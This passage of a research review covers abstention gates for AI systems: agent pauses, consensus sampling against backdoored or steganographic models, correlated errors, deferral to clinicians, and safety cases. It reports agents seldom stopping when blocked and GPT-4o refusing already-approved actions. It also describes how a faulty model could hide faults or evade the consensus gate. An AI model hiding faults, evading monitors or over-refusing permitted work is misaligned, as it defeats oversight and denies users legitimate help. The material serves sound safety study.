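They argue that current incentives discourage such pauses, much as question benchmarks reward guessing. They cite a finding that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. In tests by Wan and colleagues, agents could ask for clarification or report that they were blocked, but did so in only 7 of 219 failed runs on the 20-subtask chains. Proceeding was reasonable there, because the agents could find everything they needed. But they also stopped in only 8 of 1,710 attempts at chains that no model ever passed.

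Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 simulated requests that called for a pause and 24 that were safe to carry out. The requests concerned staff records and computer infrastructure. Each model first worked under an instruction to proceed without delay, then under an instruction to be careful, and finally with a checkpoint outside the model that could block its actions. The table shows the results for four of the models in that order:

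| Model | Hazardous requests blocked | Safe requests carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% → 83% → 90% | 79% → 4% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% → 63% → 88% | 92% → 83% → 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% → 76% → 90% | 29% → 8% → 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% → 82% → 91% | 46% → 63% → 92% |

The instruction to be careful made GPT-4o refuse nearly everything, including actions the user had already approved. The checkpoint checked that the required information was present and the system was in the expected state, and it used a second model to check that the user had given approval. It blocked more hazardous requests and let most safe ones through.

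The checkpoint may not fully explain the good results on safe requests. Models in that condition also had an instruction not to ask again once the user had approved an action, which models in the "be careful" condition lacked. With only 24 safe requests, each one changes the result by about four percentage points. The first condition pushed models to proceed, so it probably makes their ordinary behaviour look worse than it is.

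The checkpoint still missed about one hazardous request in ten. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute this to cases where the model refused on its own and never reached the checkpoint, but they also say that such refusals count as safe, so those cases should not appear as misses. If the misses were real and independent, an agent that met 20 hazardous requests would have an 88% chance of acting on at least one.

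## Hidden faults and agreement between several models

A gate can stop a faulty output only if some sign distinguishes it from an acceptable one, and some faults leave no such sign. A coding model can put a security hole in a long program, and an image model can encode a credit card number in an ordinary-looking picture of a horse. A reviewer finds nothing wrong with either output, and each model may report full confidence in its own.

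### Why the model's own report gives no bound

Suppose 1% of the programs that a model writes contain a hidden fault, and the gate releases a program only if the model's reported confidence in it is above a threshold. If reported confidence is distributed the same way for faulty and sound programs, selective risk stays at 1% whatever the coverage. If the faulty programs get the highest confidence, a stricter threshold raises selective risk, to 10% at 10% coverage and 100% at 1% coverage. A developer who can't trust the reported confidence knows only that selective risk is at most the share of all programs that are faulty, divided by coverage.

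Asking the model again doesn't solve the problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that when GPT-4.1, an older model, gave the same answer to a hard science question in at least 80% of its attempts, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Certification on test data doesn't help either, because it relies on labels from people who can't see the fault. The fault may also be a backdoor that activates only when the prompt contains a trigger that no test includes.

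Greater capability reduces accidental mistakes, but a model that hides a fault deliberately doesn't lack the ability to avoid it. A more capable reviewer may not find it either. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give the example of steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary text or images. In one scheme, a secret key determines which of its usual outputs the model produces. Averaged over all possible keys, every output is exactly as likely as it would be without a message, so a reviewer without the key learns nothing from it, however intelligent they are. (Practical versions generate the randomness from a short key, and detecting the message would then require breaking the cryptography.)

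The argument is weaker for programs. Fred Cohen showed in 1987 that no procedure can correctly identify every computer virus, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that not even a superintelligent overseer could tell whether a program contains a planted vulnerability. That is true of some programs, but a gate could release only the programs it can prove harmless and decline the rest. A more capable checker could prove more programs harmless, which would raise coverage.

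### How consensus sampling works

One model's output may look innocent while the probabilities behind it do not. A model that hides a particular message is much more likely to produce the image containing it than an ordinary model is. Consensus sampling uses this difference. It takes *k* models, an assumed number *s* of safe ones, and a limit of *R* rounds:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and have it produce a candidate output.
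2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models would have produced this exact output.
3. Accept the candidate with probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the candidate is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain.

Suppose three models give a candidate output probabilities of 2%, 2% and 3%. With *s* = 2, the algorithm accepts it 86% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.01%, 0.01% and 50%, it accepts the candidate only about 0.06% of the time, because one model is far more likely to produce it than the other two.

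The guarantee follows from multiplying two numbers. A round proposes an output with the average of all *k* probabilities and accepts it with the ratio in step 3, so it releases that output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest. For any set of unsafe outputs, these averages add up to no more than the average risk of the *s* safest models. Over *R* rounds,

risk of releasing an unsafe output ≤ *R* × average risk of the *s* safest models

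Nobody has to know which models are safe or define what counts as unsafe. The probability of abstaining in all *R* rounds is (1 − *Z*)^*R*, where *Z* is the chance that a single round accepts its candidate. *Z* is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models give that output. It is high when the models tend to give the same outputs similar probabilities.

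With *k* = 3, *s* = 2, *R* = 20, and two safe models whose average risk is one in a million, the chance of releasing an unsafe output is at most 2 in 100,000, whatever the third model does. The algorithm abstains about 1% of the time if *Z* is 0.2 and about 82% of the time if *Z* is 0.01.

This bound applies to the released-error rate, since abstentions count as safe. Selective risk is at most the average risk divided by *Z*, so the limit is 5 in a million when *Z* is 0.2 but 1 in 10,000 when *Z* is 0.01. More rounds don't change selective risk, because each round has the same odds. With *Z* at 0.01, raising *R* to 500 would cut the abstention rate to under 1%, and the released-error rate could then approach 1 in 10,000. Limiting the rounds is useful because it caps the released-error rate even if the developer doesn't know *Z*.

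The probabilities in step 2 must be accurate. If a faulty model could understate how likely it was to produce its candidate, the ratio would rise and the faulty candidate would pass the gate. The developer therefore has to run the models, or trust whoever does, and read the probabilities from the computation that generated the output, because otherwise the gate would again depend on the model's own report.

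### Where the guarantee stops

The largest obstacle is that safe models may rarely produce the same outputs. If one model always uses British spelling and another always uses American spelling, a long reply from one has almost no chance of coming from the other. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) developed the method that consensus sampling builds on in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They trained two models on separate parts of a dataset, so that a copyrighted work in one part could influence only one of them. Even models trained in the same way overlapped little on long texts. Models overlap much more easily on short, constrained answers, such as yes or no.

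A faulty model can also deliberately reduce *Z* by giving zero probability to every output the safe models might produce. In the three-model example, this lowers *Z* to half of the overlap between the two safe models, where overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. If they overlap by 0.2, *Z* is 0.1 and the algorithm abstains 12% of the time. With *s* = 1, the risk guarantee requires only one safe model, but any single model can use the same tactic to make the algorithm abstain every time, because only the smallest probability counts. Preventing this requires a majority of safe models that overlap.

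The method does not catch faults that enough of the models share. If two of the three models always insert the same vulnerability, the two safest models have an average risk of at least 50%, and the bound is useless. To defeat the method with a backdoor, an attacker therefore has to plant it in more than *k* − *s* models. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, because the same jailbreak often works on many models.

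The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so a risk of 2 in 100,000 per prompt could reach 2% over 1,000 prompts. Hidden messages can also build up across replies. Each reply can leak at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits, or about 4.4 bits when *R* is 20, so after 16 replies the bound no longer rules out leaking a 67-bit number.

### Tests on images and text

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with two ordinary sources of images and a third that hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would release a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling released no such pictures in 30 trials, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. The test was easy because both ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and the third gave its own picture a probability of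 1, which made it simple to detect. Here *Z* is about 0.5, so four rounds should still end in abstention about 6% of the time.

Language models that differ even slightly are harder to combine. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model to end their replies with a joke. One copy also learned to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling with *s* = 1 abstained on all 64 requests, because neither copy would produce the other's opening word.

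Combining the models one token (a word or part of a word) at a time gave better results. For each possible next token, the rule takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A new model trained on the resulting replies ended 94% of its own replies with the joke, never used either opening word and never abstained. But the rescaling gives up the guarantee of consensus sampling, because it can make an unlikely reply much more likely when the models disagree. The method also assumes that more models have learned the wanted behaviour than any one unwanted behaviour. In a test with four models, a version that required three to agree gave bad medical advice in 1 of 80 replies when one model had learned from bad advice, and in 36 of 80 when three had.

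### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a different remedy, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always produces an answer. It runs the same *R* rounds but keeps every rejected candidate. If all are rejected, it shortlists the candidates that came closest to acceptance, up to *s* of them. For each of these, it adds up the *k* − *s* highest probabilities that the models give it, then releases the candidate with the largest total.

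Its proof assumes that most of the models are safe and adds a term to the risk:

risk ≤ *R* × average risk of the safe models + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that the final step releases something unsafe. The proof treats the added term as negligible, which is reasonable only if the original algorithm would rarely have abstained. With *Z* at 0.01 and *R* at 20, the term is 0.82ρ. If ρ were 1%, the risk could be about 0.8%, some 400 times the original bound. There is little reason to expect ρ to be small when the safe models barely overlap, because the final step favours high-probability outputs and a faulty model can give its own output a probability near 1.

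In simulations with a safe majority, the original algorithm abstained 72% of the time. The reported "safe rate", the share of cases that ended with an output from a safe model, rose from 20% to 83% with the new algorithm. This measure counts an abstention as a failure. The same results look different when split into the report's usual rates:

| Algorithm | Abstained | Output from an unsafe model, share of all cases | Output from an unsafe model, share of released outputs |
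|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | 72% | 8% | 28% |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | 0% | 17% | 17% |

In these simulations, the new algorithm made a released output more trustworthy but more than doubled the number of outputs that came from unsafe models, though not all of these would be harmful. The algorithm suits systems in which a missing answer does serious harm. Abstaining is safer when the risk is a hidden vulnerability, because the harm comes from releasing the output.

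### How often different models make the same mistake

Any gate based on agreement depends on how often models go wrong together. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ (unrelated to the ρ above), then

chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two replies. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The table applies the formula to two judges with 8% error rates and a gate that releases a verdict only if they agree:

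| Gate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, no gate | 100% | 8% |
| Two judges agree, independent errors | 85% | 0.8% |
| Two judges agree, correlation of 0.56 | 94% | 5.1% |

A gate that answers only when several models agree loses most of its benefit when the models make the same errors. Shared errors also raise coverage, the share of questions the gate answers, so it looks better to a developer who tracks only how often it declines.

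Buying models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In the same study, leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection between them.

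Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that pairing models from different families lowered error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly. Because individual error rates also mattered, a more independent partner did not help if it was less accurate.

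Testing two models on contradictory claims can reveal some shared errors without labels. For example, both models can be given "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims is false. The check misses cases in which both accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum rate of shared error. For one pair of models, 37% of the claims that both accepted were false, but the check could show only that at least 11% were.

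The bound on the shortfall also applies to larger groups of models, because a gate can't choose a right answer that none of them produced. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. No way of choosing among their answers could have brought the shortfall across the 330 problems below 5.2%. An estimate from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%, so such estimates can badly understate how often every model in a group fails on the same problem.

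Voting may not get close to that limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Choosing models that write differently helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared groups of five models that answered only if at least three agreed. Groups chosen for differences in how they wrote replies to unrelated prompts gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, while other equally capable groups gave 12.7. When four had to agree, the more diverse groups abstained more often but were no more accurate when they answered.

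For programs, developers can compare behaviour instead of text. Three sound programs may share almost no wording, which would make consensus sampling abstain, but they should give the same result on the same input. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write 48 versions of a missile-launch program and ran each on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three versions still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Such a vote could also override a planted fault that changes one program's result, but it would miss a fault that secretly copies data while the program returns the right result. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, so a clearer specification might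 prevent errors that adding more versions would not.

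## What happens to the cases the system declines

Most cases that a system declines still need a decision from someone. If a program leaves a scan to a radiologist and the radiologist misses the tumour, the patient is no better off than if the program had missed it. The failure rate of the whole arrangement therefore has two parts:

total failure rate = released-error rate + share declined × fallback's error rate on the declined cases

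If nobody handles the declined cases and a missing answer does harm, the fallback's error rate is 100% and the total equals the shortfall rate. If a missing answer does no harm, the total equals the released-error rate. Most fallbacks, including an agent's safe stop, fall between these two cases.

### Why the fallback's average error rate misleads

Suppose a system receives 10,000 cases, answers 6,000 with an error rate of 0.5%, and passes the other 4,000 to people. The system declined those 4,000 because they were hard, and people get 6% of them wrong. That is 240 errors, or 270 with the system's 30. People would get only 3% of all 10,000 cases wrong, but applying that rate to the declined cases would give 120 errors and underestimate the total at 150.

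| Who decides | Errors on the 6,000 | Errors on the 4,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| System and people, naive estimate | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| System and people, true figure | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| System alone, if it gets 10% of the 4,000 wrong | 30 | 400 | 430 |
| System alone, if it gets 5% of the 4,000 wrong | 30 | 200 | 230 |

The arrangement prevents 30 failures compared with people alone, all among the cases the system answers. It improves on the system alone only if people make fewer errors on the 4,000 declined cases than the system would have made. Abstaining prevents 160 failures if the system would have got 10% of those cases wrong, but adds 40 if it would have got only 5% wrong. Selective risk is 0.5% either way, so it can't be used to determine whether abstention helped.

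The quality of the fallback also varies widely. Radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays ranges from 53.6% to 95.5%, depending on their experience and the condition, according to the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

A system that performs worse than people overall can still improve results if it leaves the cases it is less sure of to them. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* tested this in a simulation on old scans. Working alone, the AI system had a sensitivity (the share of cancers detected) 2.6 percentage points below a single radiologist's and a specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) 2.0 points below. When it decided only the 63% of cases in which it was most confident and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone and specificity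 was 1.0 point higher.

### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold declines the cases that are hard for the system, even if they are harder still for the person who gets them. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer, a method that takes the person's abilities into account. In the paper's example, a program is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. A confidence threshold would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty.

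Chow's rule uses the same penalty *d* for every declined case. Learning to defer replaces it with the person's expected loss on each case, and Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent if that loss never varies. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all errors count equally:

hand over the case if P(person is right | input) ≥ P(system's best answer is right | input)

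If asking the person has a cost, their advantage has to be large enough to cover it.

In the 10,000-case example, suppose the system would get 10% of the 4,000 hard cases wrong and is equally confident in all of them. People get 15% wrong in 1,000 of these cases and 3% wrong in the other 3,000, again making 240 errors. No confidence threshold can separate the two groups. A system that has learned where people do badly would answer the 1,000 itself, making 100 errors where people would make 150. Total failures would fall from 270 to 220, and people would have 1,000 fewer cases to handle.

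Mozannar and Sontag learn this rule by adding a "defer" output to an ordinary classifier and training it on cases that have both a correct label and a person's answer. In each case, training raises the score of the correct label, and also raises the score of "defer" if the person was right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, "defer" gets the highest score when the person is more likely to be right than the system.

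Training the classifier and the gate together can also change the system's answers. Suppose a person is always right about the larger of two groups of cases, and the classifier can only draw a straight boundary between labels. If the classifier is trained alone, its boundary may fit both groups badly. If it is trained with the gate, the gate can send the larger group to the person, and the boundary can be fitted to the smaller one. The classifier's accuracy across all cases may then fall, even though the classifier and the person together make fewer errors.

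The main practical difficulty is getting data on people's decisions. Training requires their decisions on all kinds of cases, and Madras and colleagues used partly simulated data because real decisions were hard to obtain. Once the system is in use, people no longer see the cases it answers, so nobody can tell whether people have become better or worse at those cases unless a random sample still goes to them.

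### Testing the system and its reviewers together

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents READY, a method developed at Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use with human review. READY measures reliability as the share of all cases that end correctly, whether the agent or a person decides them (one minus the total failure rate). The method chooses the cheapest review policy that meets a reliability target on one half of the test cases, then checks it on the other half. The policy qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on reliability also meets the target.

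They tested 16 systems on 750 audits of patient records. One audit, for example, asks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence score, and the gate sent verdicts with low scores to a reviewer. The target was 76% reliability, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. The table shows five of the systems:

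| System | Accuracy without review | Sent to reviewers | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Reviewer accuracy needed to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | Cannot qualify |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

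Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence scores more reliably ranked correct answers above wrong ones. GLM-5.2 sent so few cases to reviewers that even perfect reviewers could not have raised its lower bound to 76%. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the target on the first half of the cases, so it qualified only because reviewers decided every case.

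The share of cases sent to reviewers at a single target is a rough measure, because a system with few distinct confidence values may have to send far more cases than the target requires. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its answers better, but it sent 61.9% of cases to reviewers, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3.

Assuming reviewers decide 90% of cases correctly, the gate reduces their work but increases errors. If they decided every case, 10% of the decisions would be wrong. When Sonnet 5 decides about 70% of the cases, 14.4% of all decisions are wrong, because about 16% of the verdicts it releases are wrong. The saved work may justify the extra errors in a routine audit but not in a diagnosis.

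The 90% accuracy figure for reviewers is also the weakest part of the evidence, because nobody measured it. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases a gate sends to people may be harder than average. In the 10,000-case example, people's error rate on those cases was double their average. If the reviewers' error rate here doubled from 10% to 20%, three of the 15 qualifying systems would no longer qualify, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Luna.

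### Results from cancer screening

Hospitals have begun to measure what happens to both answered and declined cases. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites in Germany. The AI system tagged scans as normal when it was confident, warned radiologists about highly suspicious ones, and left the rest unclassified. Radiologists still read every scan, which made it possible to check the tags. The results for the 260,739 women whose radiologists used the system were:

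| AI result | Scans | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 154,891 | 20 | 0.13 |
| Unclassified or suspicious | 105,848 | 1,659 | 15.7 |

If nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the screening programme would have missed those 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that it would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without AI, compared with 17.6% more when radiologists read everything. The count of 20 excludes any cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed. Radiologists chose when to use the system, so the comparison with screening without AI depends on statistical adjustments.

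A Spanish trial published in 2026 excluded about two-thirds of scans from human reading. Cancer detection rose by 15%, but the share of women called back for further tests rose by nearly as much, as Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

Skin cancer screening gives a less favourable picture. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that an AI system assessed at a hospital department in north-west England. Of these, 711 went straight to a dermatologist's clinic. A dermatologist reviewed the other 519 remotely, including every lesion that the system would have discharged:

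- The system could not assess the images of 208 lesions. The study's totals imply that the reviewer discharged 43 of these and sent 165 to the clinic.
- The system suggested a diagnosis for the other 311. The reviewer discharged 231 and sent 80 to the clinic, where biopsies found four cancers that the system had judged benign.

Without the remote review, the hospital would have missed those four cancers. The true number of missed cancers could be higher, because the patients the reviewer discharged did not have biopsies.

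Among the biopsied lesions, the system identified 95.3% of cancers, while dermatologists gave cancer as their first diagnosis for 88.5%. Dermatologists were still suspicious enough of the other 11.5% to order biopsies. The system also classed 79% of the harmless lesions as cancer, compared with 39% for dermatologists. These percentages cover only the images the system could assess.

### Reviewers' workload and attention

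The fallback's error rate can change once the system is in use. In the 10,000-case example, the advantage over people alone disappears if people's error rate on the hard cases rises from 6% to 6.75%. Fatigue or lack of time could easily cause such a small increase.

Declined cases also tend to take longer. In the German study, radiologists averaged 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Removing the scans tagged as normal would have cut the number of scans by 59% but the reading time by only about 46%. A manager who cut staff in proportion to the number of scans would leave the remaining radiologists with too little time.

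The number of declined cases can also rise suddenly, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner and the gate rejects the unfamiliar images. Suppose the system in the example declines 5,000 cases instead of 4,000, but people can handle only 4,000. If people still get 6% of those wrong and the system gets 0.5% of the 5,000 it answers wrong, there are 265 wrong decisions and 1,000 cases with no decision. If a missing decision does as much harm as a wrong one, total failures rise from 270 to 1,265, although the released-error rate has fallen.

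People may also lose the skills they need to handle difficult cases. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that automation erodes the skill and attention people need when it fails. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans gets less practice with ordinary ones, and may find it harder to recognise unusual ones.

In the German data, radiologists may have looked less carefully at scans the AI system had tagged as normal. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 of these scans when at least one radiologist used the system, and 0.23 when neither used it and so neither saw the tags. But a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and the two sets of scans may have differed because radiologists chose when to use the system.

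### Pressure to answer more cases

Human review is expensive, so organisations have a reason to lower the threshold and let the system answer more cases. Suppose the system in the 10,000-case example takes over 2,000 of the 4,000 hard cases and gets 8% of them wrong, where people would have got 5% wrong. Its selective risk rises to 2.4%, which looks better than people's overall error rate of 3%. But total failures rise from 270 to 330, more than the 300 expected if people handled every case. The manager should have compared the system's error rate with people's on the 2,000 transferred cases.

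Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that companies add to this pressure when they judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how few exchanges they need. Even a necessary question counts against an agent on both measures.

UK policy now allows AI systems to discharge patients from skin cancer screening without human review. Earnshaw and colleagues argue that removing the review may be premature, although it can look like an easy saving because the review found only four extra cancers.

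### How people respond to a system that abstains

The calculations so far treat every released answer as final. In practice, a person often decides whether to accept it, and abstention may affect that decision. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 455 people recruited online, reported in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*.

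Participants made eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card or an investment. Each time, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their mind. One group received advice on every decision. The other group learned that the AI would advise selectively, and on two of decisions three to six it displayed only "No advice available." Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, where Wolczynski and colleagues measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation:

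| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant, but the fall among non-experts was not significant on its own. The two changes roughly cancel out across the whole sample, so an average would have hidden them. People's belief in their own expertise predicted how they responded, but their actual accuracy did not.

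Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from losing interest in the advice. When their initial answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Among those who experienced abstention, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. This comparison is exploratory and rests on only 182 responses.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort. Self-rated experts reported about 20% less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, while non-experts reported no change. But reduced effort accounted for only an estimated 2.3 points of the 15-percentage-point difference, so most of the increase remains unexplained.

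In this experiment, the AI's advice was always sound, and the AI withheld it at random, so accepting more of it could do no harm. A real system releases some wrong answers, and people who accept more advice will also accept more of these errors. Whether abstention then reduces the total failure rate depends on how often people reject the wrong answers the system releases.

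## Building and judging a safety case that depends on abstention

Before deploying an abstaining system, a developer has to show that its gate and fallback together keep harm low enough. In many industries, the document that does this is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting, and traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

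One common notation divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the assistant releases at most ten wrong answers a year". Evidence is data, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) adds defeaters, which are reasons for doubt. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of 30 wrong answers last year. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as mistakes in the test labels. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accurate, does not support the claim, perhaps because the test questions came from a different kind of hospital.

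Some safety cases argue that a system is unable to cause the harm at all. A case that depends on abstention accepts that the system makes dangerous errors, and argues that the gate withholds nearly all of them and that something safe handles whatever the gate declines. This requires seven claims:

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm comes from released outputs | An analysis of how each kind of harm happens | Harm from a missing answer or an omitted step |
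| A safe fallback exists | Trials in which the system declines and someone takes over | Declined cases that nobody can handle in time |
| The target lies above the signal floor | Error rates at the required coverage | A group of errors with top confidence scores |
| The score stays valid in deployment | Labelled samples from current use | Errors that rise while confidence stays high |
| The error rate is certified | An error count on fresh, correctly labelled cases | Reused test data, or labels that share the system's mistakes |
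| The fallback can carry the load | People's error rates and times on declined cases | A backlog, or more errors than the case assumed |
| Coverage will not rise without new evidence | A locked threshold and a rule for changing it | A lower threshold with no new test |

### An assistant for drug-dose questions

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 questions a year from pharmacists about drug doses. Without a gate, it would answer them all and get 92% right, releasing 8,000 wrong answers. With the gate, it releases answers to 70% of the questions, and the developer claims that at most 10 of those answers a year are wrong. To meet that claim, the gate has to withhold about 99.9% of the wrong answers while releasing about three-quarters of the right ones.

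The harm here comes mostly from released outputs, because pharmacists can look up the doses the assistant declines to give. But an answer can be dangerous because of what it leaves out, such as a warning that patients with kidney disease need half the dose. The developer has to count such an answer as wrong, even if every statement in it is true.

Omissions are a bigger problem for agents. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on tasks with separate tests for whether a program works and whether it is secure. Among the working programs written by an agent based on GLM-5.3, 81% failed the security tests. The agent had taken a forbidden action in 30% of these runs and had left out a required one in 57%. The split is approximate because some runs contained both and a language model assigned the causes. A gate that blocked every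 forbidden action would still have left about 57% of the runs insecure, because blocking an action does not supply a missing one. In one example, an agent using another model added a "remember me" option to a backup program but no check for expired sessions, so old login cookies kept working.

A gate could withhold the finished program only if it detected what was missing. In a separate test by Feng and colleagues, the best of 14 existing models found 49% of such omissions, and a model trained to find them found 58%. With the trained model's help, an agent completed 15.1% of tasks securely, up from 6.5%. Declining tasks could not have produced that improvement, because the agent had to complete more tasks securely.

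The fallback in the pharmacy is the pharmacist, who needs current references and enough time to use them. The developer can check this by having the assistant decline random questions on ordinary working days and recording how long pharmacists take to answer and how often they are right. If the pharmacy has cancelled its reference subscription because the assistant seemed to make it unnecessary, the claim fails.

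### A misconception that passes the gate

The assistant's 92% accuracy is high enough for the target, since 70% would be just enough with a perfect ordering. The claim about the signal floor depends on the errors in which the assistant is most confident. Suppose one question in 2,000 triggers a confident misconception, perhaps about a drug whose dose often appeared in the wrong units in the training text. The assistant would then release 50 wrong answers a year, five times the limit.

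Raising the threshold does not help if these answers have the highest confidence scores. Halving coverage to 35% would still release all 50 of them. Selective risk would double from 0.07% to 0.14%, and pharmacists would have 35,000 more questions to answer. The developer would have to withhold almost every answer to meet the limit this way.

Better information could make abstention useful again. If the misconceptions all concern 20 drugs that account for 2% of questions, the gate can decline every question about those drugs. Coverage falls by at most two percentage points, and all 50 errors disappear. The gate could instead compare each answer with a table of approved doses and withhold any that don't match. If this caught 90% of the misconceptions, five would remain, which would leave room for only five other errors a year. The developer could also correct the model itself. Whichever remedy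 they choose, they have to certify the changed system on new questions, because they designed the remedy using the old ones.

A score that works well at launch may not stay valid. To address this, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends detectors of unfamiliar inputs, as part of a safety case that the developer maintains throughout the system's life. Such a detector might flag questions about a newly approved drug, but it would miss a change in the recommended dose of an old drug, because the questions would look the same as before. If one question in 5,000 were about that drug, the assistant could release 20 outdated answers a year with high confidence.

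The developer therefore also needs to check released answers, but a small audit finds rare errors slowly. If the assistant made 50 errors a year, pharmacists who checked 1,000 random released answers a month would have only about an even chance of finding one in any given month. The pharmacy should also review the assistant whenever a dose guideline changes, without waiting for errors to appear.

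### Certifying ten errors a year

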